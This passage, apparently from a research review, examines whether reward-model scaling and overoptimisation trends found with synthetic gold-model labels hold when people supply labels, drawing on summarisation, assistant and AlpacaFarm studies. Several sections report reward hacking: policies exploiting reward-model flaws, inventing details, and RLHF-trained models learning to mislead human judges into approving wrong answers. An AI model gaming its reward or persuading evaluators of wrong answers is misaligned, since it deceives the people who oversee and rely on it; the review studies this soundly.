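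To check that the preference data wasn't responsible, the team trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The gap between them narrowed during the first third of training but did not close. In further runs, the two came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then models built on Qwen still differed from both. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on fewer than 100,000 comparisons, as did Coste and colleagues, so such inherited preferences could well have survived in both studies.

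One-word answers are a narrow test, and Christian and colleagues examined only a few kinds of value. They also found, using the language models' own word probabilities, that the gap between the two families on the words "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size. If families become more distinctive with scale, a large proxy will resemble a large gold model from its own family more closely than a small proxy does, for reasons unrelated to the preference data.

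Choosing a gold model from a different family reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. In a second dataset, a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

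These are factual questions, and errors in judging quality may overlap less. If the pattern carries over, though, larger proxies share more errors with the gold model because they are also more accurate. This can change the shape of a trend as well as its steepness. Suppose the gold model matches people on 79% of pairs. A small proxy agrees with the gold model 75% of the time, whether the gold model is right or wrong. A larger proxy agrees with it on 80% of the pairs it gets right and 95% of those it gets wrong. Agreement with the gold model rises from 75% to 83%, which would look like a clear benefit from size in the experiment, but agreement with people stays at about 64%.

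Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when they used one model instead of the answer key to grade other models' answers. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and the effect was strongest for some models from its own developer. Gold models normally score weaker models, so the same inflation could affect their scores.

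### What the label shows and what the person wanted

Even a perfect record of human choices would not fully measure the quality of answers, because people choose the answer that looks best to them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also affected how well people spotted errors, and their overall preference scores underweighted factual accuracy.

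Optimisation widens the gap between what people approve and what is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models on question answering and programming, then had people judge whether the outputs were correct. Human approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 points in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely improved. On question answering, people also marked more wrong answers as correct with complete confidence than before training. Models trained on the reward the researchers intended, rather than an imperfect proxy, misled people far less often when they were wrong.

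The researchers could see this because the tasks had right answers to check against. A gold-model experiment has no such check, so if the gold model had learned to reward persuasive wrong answers, those answers would count as successes.

A bigger proxy trained on more comparisons predicts the labels better but leaves the gap between the labels and what people wanted unchanged. Better proxies may expose that gap more, because a policy can be optimised further against them before the gold score falls, and so can move further towards whatever the labels wrongly reward. In the fitted curves, $\beta$ would keep falling as the proxy grew, but the quality people care about could peak at a divergence that would not depend on proxy size.

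## Do the trends hold when people supply the labels?

People can label the comparisons that a reward model learns from, and they can judge the answers that optimisation produces. Human labels are plentiful because every developer who uses RLHF collects them, and researchers can use them to test whether larger reward models, or ones trained on more data, predict people's choices better. Human judgments of heavily optimised answers are scarce, but they are the only way to test whether quality peaks for people at the same point as it does for a gold model.

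### Larger reward models predict people's choices better

The best-supported trend is that larger reward models are more accurate. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on human comparisons of summaries. Accuracy rose 1.8 points per doubling in size, or about 11 points over that range. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained on all the data, approached the accuracy of a single human labeler.

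Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a wider range of sizes, with seven reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, about twelve doublings. They trained the models on the choices of crowdworkers, who chatted with an AI assistant and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of size. The line was straighter for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the two mixed. On Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data, accuracy followed no simple trend, so the 1.8 points per doubling may be an average over an uneven curve.

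Human labels also produced better-calibrated scores than noise-free labels did. Gao and colleagues had to rescale their proxies' scores because noise-free labels make a proxy overconfident. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness reward models needed no such correction, because the score gap between two replies accurately predicted how often crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring one. But calibration got worse at high scores, and optimisation pushes the policy towards those scores.

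### More comparisons help, but less and less

Stiennon and colleagues varied the training data from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that reward model accuracy rose about 1.1 points per doubling. The next doubling would cost about $64,000 at Lambert's low estimate of about a dollar per comparison, and would add about one point. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

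These results can't distinguish the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve of Aouad and colleagues from a plain logarithm. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, the last doubling raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by 93% as much as the first. With an average gain of 1.1 points per doubling, the gains from the first and last doublings would differ by less than a tenth of a point. The measurements also differ, since Aouad and colleagues recorded the peak gold score of optimised answers, while the human-label studies recorded accuracy on ordinary pairs.

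No one has tested with human labels whether reward models learn almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons, as Gao and colleagues' proxies did. Stiennon and colleagues started at 8,000. Bai and colleagues pretrained their reward models on comparisons from public websites, so those models had already learned something about preferences before training on crowdworker labels.

### More votes from one group, no gain with another

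Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, found a scaling trend on some human preferences but not on others. They trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, using readers' votes as labels. On held-out pairs from the same source, accuracy rose with more training data and larger models.

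They then tested the models on three sets of preferences between chatbot answers, one labeled by users of Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing chatbots), one by trained annotators, and one by GPT-4 with some human checking. The loss on these sets soon stopped falling, and on some it rose as training went on. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well. But the loss kept falling on tests where one answer contained a planted error, and the largest model's loss also kept falling on mathematics and coding, so the models were still learning.

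Wang and colleagues suspect that their reward models and the human labelers favor different styles. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of the Stack Exchange pairs where voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those where voters had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about level on the pairs where the longer answer won and kept rising on the others. More data made the models less dependent on length, which is a disadvantage when the test labels come from people who like long answers. After adjusting for length and formatting, the team found that the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on both human-labeled sets. More training data still didn't help, and they have no firm explanation for that.

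This contradicts the broad claim that more human preference data always brings a reward model closer to human preferences, but not the narrower trend measured in gold-model experiments. In those experiments, one gold model labels both the training and test comparisons, so more labels can only bring the proxy closer to that model. When people supply the labels, the 15-millionth vote from Stack Exchange may add no information about what a Chatbot Arena user wants.

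The same study also measures the effect of model size more directly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three smaller preference datasets, without the Stack Exchange training, and tested them on the Chatbot Arena votes. The accuracies are adjusted for style.

| Training data | Comparisons | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% | 65.1% |
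| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2% | 68.1% |

The larger model scored higher every time, but a tenfold increase in size added only 1.4 to 2.0 points. That is about half a point per doubling, much less than the 1.8 points per doubling in the summarisation study. Noise in single votes probably hides part of the gain. The smaller model did no better with 100,000 comparisons from one source than with 7,000 from another, so the choice of source can outweigh a fourteenfold difference in quantity.

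### The same methods under human and simulated labels

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the closest side-by-side test of human and synthetic labels in *AlpacaFarm*, the toolkit that later supplied Coste and colleagues' gold model. They ran several training methods with people as both labelers and judges, and again with language models in both roles. Their simulated annotator was a chat model that read two answers and picked one. Like a gold reward model, it replaced human labelers, but it gave no numerical score.

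They began by fine-tuning LLaMA, an open language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. This starting policy wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers picked the better answer in each pair, for about $3,000 in total. To simulate the crowdworkers, they built 13 annotators from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, each with its own prompt or settings. They then replaced half of the simulated training labels with coin tosses, which flipped about a quarter of all the training labels.

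The 13 simulated annotators together agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of pairs, and a fourth person agreed with that majority on 66%. One GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. By this measure the simulation is as good as a person, though it may make mistakes on different pairs. The simulated annotators tended to favour the first answer and answers from the model they were running on. The team randomised the order of the answers to remove the first bias.

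Each system then answered 805 new instructions, and a judge compared its answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. These are the win rates of the six systems that the team trained and put through both versions.

| System | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on best-of-n answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
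| Starting policy | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, no preference labels | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the starting policy and the model fine-tuned on all the examples, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. Dubois and colleagues' main figure is 0.98, which includes four models that others had trained. These range from the untuned LLaMA, which people preferred 6.5% of the time, to GPT-4, which they preferred 69.8% of the time, and almost any judge would put those two in the right order.

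The sizes of the gains agree less well. PPO improved on the starting policy by 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people. Fine-tuning on best-of-n answers gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers made no difference in simulation and lost 6.4 points with people. The standard error on each win rate is nearly two points, so some of this is chance, but the simulation would often have misled a researcher who wanted to know how much a method helps, and not only which method is best.

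The team also had people judge policies that had trained on simulated labels. This comes close to testing whether gains measured by the synthetic judge remain when people do the judging.

| Policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| PPO on consistent GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO on noisy simulated labels | 43% |

In simulation, PPO on the noisy labels looked about ten points better than the starting policy, but people saw no improvement. The policy had learned to score well with the simulated annotators in ways that people didn't value. The sample answers to the question of who made Berlin suggest how. The starting policy gave one vague sentence, while the policy trained on simulated labels wrote a long history with an invented Roman conquest and an invented city called "Berlinium". The policy trained on human labels also wrote a long answer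 with invented details, including a Mayor Otto von Bismarck, so human labels did not prevent this kind of failure.

All of these reward models had 7 billion parameters and trained on 10,000 comparisons. AlpacaFarm therefore supports using synthetic labels to rank methods, but it can't show whether trends with model size or amount of data carry over to human labels.

### Rise and fall, with and without noise

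In the same study, Dubois and colleagues gradually increased optimisation, using more PPO updates or a larger $n$, and plotted the win rate against the reward model's score. The win rate rose and then fell with human labels and human judges, and also with the 13 simulated annotators and a quarter of labels flipped. It never fell with labels from one consistent GPT-4 prompt. With those labels, best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the human result.

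To find the cause, they removed the flips and the variety of annotators separately and reran best-of-n. The flips caused most of the decline. Without them, neither the single GPT-4 prompt nor the pool of 13 showed any decline.

Their measurements of how consistent each kind of annotator was allow a rough comparison of the noise. They recorded how often one label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source. If every label is wrong independently with probability $\eta$, the majority of three is wrong with probability $\mu = 3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$, and the disagreement rate is

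$$\eta(1-\mu) + (1-\eta)\,\mu$$

Solving for $\eta$ converts each measured rate into an equivalent flip rate. The GPT-4 prompt with added flips has no published disagreement rate, so its flip rate below combines the prompt's own 8% with the added 25%.

| Source of training labels | Disagreement with majority | Equivalent flip rate | Did the win rate fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | 8% | No |
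| 13 annotators | 26% | 20% | No |
| People | 35% | 27% | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt, 25% flipped | | 29% | Apparently, but less |
| 13 annotators, 25% flipped | 43% | 35% | Yes |

This order is what we would expect if label noise makes the fall happen earlier. Human labels are noisier than those in both settings that showed no fall and cleaner than those in both simulated settings that showed one. The conversion assumes that errors are random and equally likely on every pair, which isn't true of people, so the rates are only rough estimates.

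The human and simulated curves agree partly by design. Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels and chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates at which the simulated curve fell. The simulated fall therefore doesn't independently confirm the human one. The human result doesn't depend on the simulation, and it agrees with the summarisation experiment of Stiennon and colleagues, in which labelers' preferences also rose and then dropped as optimisation increased.

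Human preference declines more clearly with PPO than with best-of-n. In the published win rates, people preferred best-of-16 answers 51% of the time and best-of-1,024 answers 50.7% of the time, which looks more like a plateau than a decline. PPO performance peaked after 40 to 80 of the full run's 390 updates.

The two kinds of label may also lead to different kinds of failure. During PPO on human labels, the average answer shrank from 683 characters at update 40 to 496 at update 200. On noisy simulated labels, it grew from 638 at update 20 to 863 at update 80. PPO also needed a KL penalty ten times as strong with human labels as with simulated ones. Developers can use a simulation to choose a method, but they would have to tune it again on human data.

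### What this means for noise-free gold labels

Noise-free labels can still produce overoptimisation. AlpacaFarm did not find it with such labels, but Gao and colleagues did, with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The difference probably lies in the proxy reward models. Those of Gao and colleagues had at most 3 billion parameters, and most were far smaller than AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter models.

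A reward model trained on human labels has errors from wrong labels as well as from limited capacity and data. For the same proxy size and number of comparisons, the noise-free curves therefore probably peak later and higher than curves for human labels would, as the flipped-label experiments of Coste and colleagues already suggested.

It is unknown how far human labels move the peak. In AlpacaFarm, the win rate with clean labels was still rising at $n = 1{,}024$, while with human labels $n = 16$ did as well as any larger $n$. By the best-of-n formula, these values of $n$ correspond to 5.9 and 1.8 nats of divergence. If the same gap held in general, a developer who took a stopping point from a noise-free experiment would optimise more than three times as far, in nats, as human preferences justify. But this is a result for one reward model on one task, and the clean labels also came from a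 different judge.

Random label noise doesn't seem to cancel the benefit of a larger proxy. When Coste and colleagues ran their size sweep on the flipped labels, larger proxies still reached higher gold scores.

### Do larger reward models resist optimisation for longer?

This trend matters most to developers deciding how large a reward model to train, and it has the weakest human evidence. Bai and colleagues came closest to a full test. They wrote that the rigorous method would be to have crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training, but that this is slow and expensive. For most of their experiments, they instead split their human comparison data into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They then trained a policy against a reward model from one half and scored its replies with reward models from the other.

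The two reward models gave similar scores early in training, but later the one that the policy had trained against gave higher scores, a sign that the policy was exploiting flaws specific to that model. Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust than smaller ones. In one set of runs, they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size, then scored those policies with a 52-billion-parameter reward model. The policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly.

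This agrees with the gold-model result, but it has three weaknesses as human evidence. First, the judge was another reward model, though one trained on human labels. Second, both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, so any bias they shared would raise both scores. For example, crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, and reward models trained on either half could learn to score such replies highly. Bai and colleagues say that problems of this kind keep their experiments from being conclusive. Third, the policy grew along with the reward model, while Gao and colleagues kept the policy the same size throughout. Bai and colleagues had also collected nearly all their comparisons from 52-billion-parameter models, so a small policy's replies were unlike most of the data that any of the reward models had trained on.

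Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare a few of their policies. Because a reward model's scores predict human choices, they could convert them to the Elo scale, on which one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points. If training raises the score by two points, people should prefer the trained policy 88% of the time. Crowdworkers did prefer the trained policies to the starting one, but by margins that didn't match the predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to the policies' replies moving away from the reward model's training data. They compared predictions with human choices only for 52-billion-parameter models, so the results don't show how well the predictions hold for smaller ones.

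Among these studies, only Stiennon and colleagues varied the reward model while keeping the policy fixed and had people judge the results. They ran best-of-n up to $n = 2{,}048$, or 6.6 nats, on answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. They selected answers with their two main reward models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and with an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter one trained on about 75% as much data. They also used ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

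People's preference for summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than their preference for summaries chosen by any of the reward models. This supports the general idea that a better proxy allows more optimisation. But the team drew no conclusion about how the two sizes of reward model differed, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

They also trained full policies at both sizes, and labelers preferred the larger policy's summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy beat them about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length that lowered its rate by about five points. Each reward model was the same size as its policy, so the gain could have come from either. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced this work with open models of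 up to 6.9 billion parameters and again found better summaries at larger sizes, but it used GPT-3.5 as the judge.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) showed that reward models predicted individual users' preferences better as both the models and the dataset grew, but those users were simulated. The data came from PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. Each prompt in PRISM belongs to one person, and the method needs many people's opinions of the same answers, so language models played the users and supplied the extra labels. The only real users were 28 volunteers in a separate test, who preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time. That test did not vary the size of the reward model or the amount of training data.

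In a footnote, Gao and colleagues mention "visually similar results" on the WebGPT question-answering task, without specifying whether people or a gold model labeled the comparisons. The WebGPT project used human labelers, but everything else in the 2022 study used synthetic labels. The footnote is therefore evidence that the curves appear on a second task, but not that they hold when people supply the labels.

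### Fresh comparisons and the shape of the proxy score

Human preferences confirm a prediction about retraining that comes from gold-model experiments. Bai and colleagues trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only data from early models, and the other used an even mixture of early data, data from best-of-n sampling and data from policies already trained with human feedback. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Because the datasets were the same size and the settings were identical, the gain came from which answers people had compared. This agrees with the synthetic results of Wolf and colleagues and of Asghari and colleagues, but here people supplied both the labels and the final judgments.

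Reward models were also less accurate on better answers. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on pairs from the early models, 70% on the best-of-n data and 67% on pairs from the trained policies. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models were right on 62% of comparisons between summaries from their trained policies. Lower accuracy could mean that the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers, or only that two good answers are closer in quality. Human labels alone can't show which explanation is right, but a gold model could, because it gives the size of the gap between the two answers.

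The proxy score itself behaved as in the synthetic experiments. Bai and colleagues found that it rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{D_{KL}}$ for much of training, and they offer a short explanation. Suppose training changes the policy by a small amount $\delta$. The divergence from the starting policy is zero when $\delta$ is zero and can't be negative, so it starts out proportional to $\delta^2$. The reward has no reason to be at a maximum before training, so it changes in proportion to $\delta$:

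$$D_{KL} \approx c\,\delta^2, \qquad \text{reward gain} \approx g\,\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{reward gain} \approx \frac{g}{\sqrt{c}}\,\sqrt{D_{KL}}$$

Doubling a small change to the policy roughly doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL divergence, so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. This holds for any smooth reward, whether it comes from people, a gold model or a word count. Finding the same pattern with human labels is therefore only weak evidence that gold-model results carry over.

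### The trends side by side

| Trend | Synthetic evidence | Human evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward models do better | Gao and colleagues: higher gold peaks from 3M to 3B parameters | Stiennon and colleagues: 1.8 points of accuracy per doubling. Bai and colleagues: steady gains from 13M to 52B. Wang and colleagues: 1.4 to 2.0 points for a tenfold increase | Confirmed for predicting people's choices. Barely tested for the quality of optimised answers |
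| More comparisons help, with diminishing returns | Aouad and colleagues: peak gold score grows with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | Stiennon and colleagues: 1.1 points per doubling. Bai and colleagues: growth with the logarithm. Wang and colleagues: no gain on chat preferences from more Stack Exchange votes | Confirmed when training and test labels come from the same source. Contradicted across sources. Exact curve not tested |
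| Quality rises, then falls | Gao and colleagues, with noise-free labels. Coste and colleagues, more clearly with flipped labels | Stiennon and colleagues on summaries. Dubois and colleagues on instructions | Confirmed, and probably earlier with human labels than with noise-free ones |
| Larger reward models resist optimisation for longer | Gao and colleagues: $\beta$ falls as the proxy grows | Bai and colleagues: yes, but another reward model was the judge. Stiennon and colleagues: two sizes, no reported difference | Not properly tested |
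| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change smoothly with size | Gao and colleagues | None of these studies fitted the formulas to human judgments | Not tested |
| Fresh comparisons from the improved policy help | Wolf and colleagues, Asghari and colleagues | Bai and colleagues: crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on mixed data | Confirmed |
| Proxy score grows roughly with $\sqrt{D_{KL}}$ | Gao and colleagues | Bai and colleagues | Confirmed, but expected for almost any reward |
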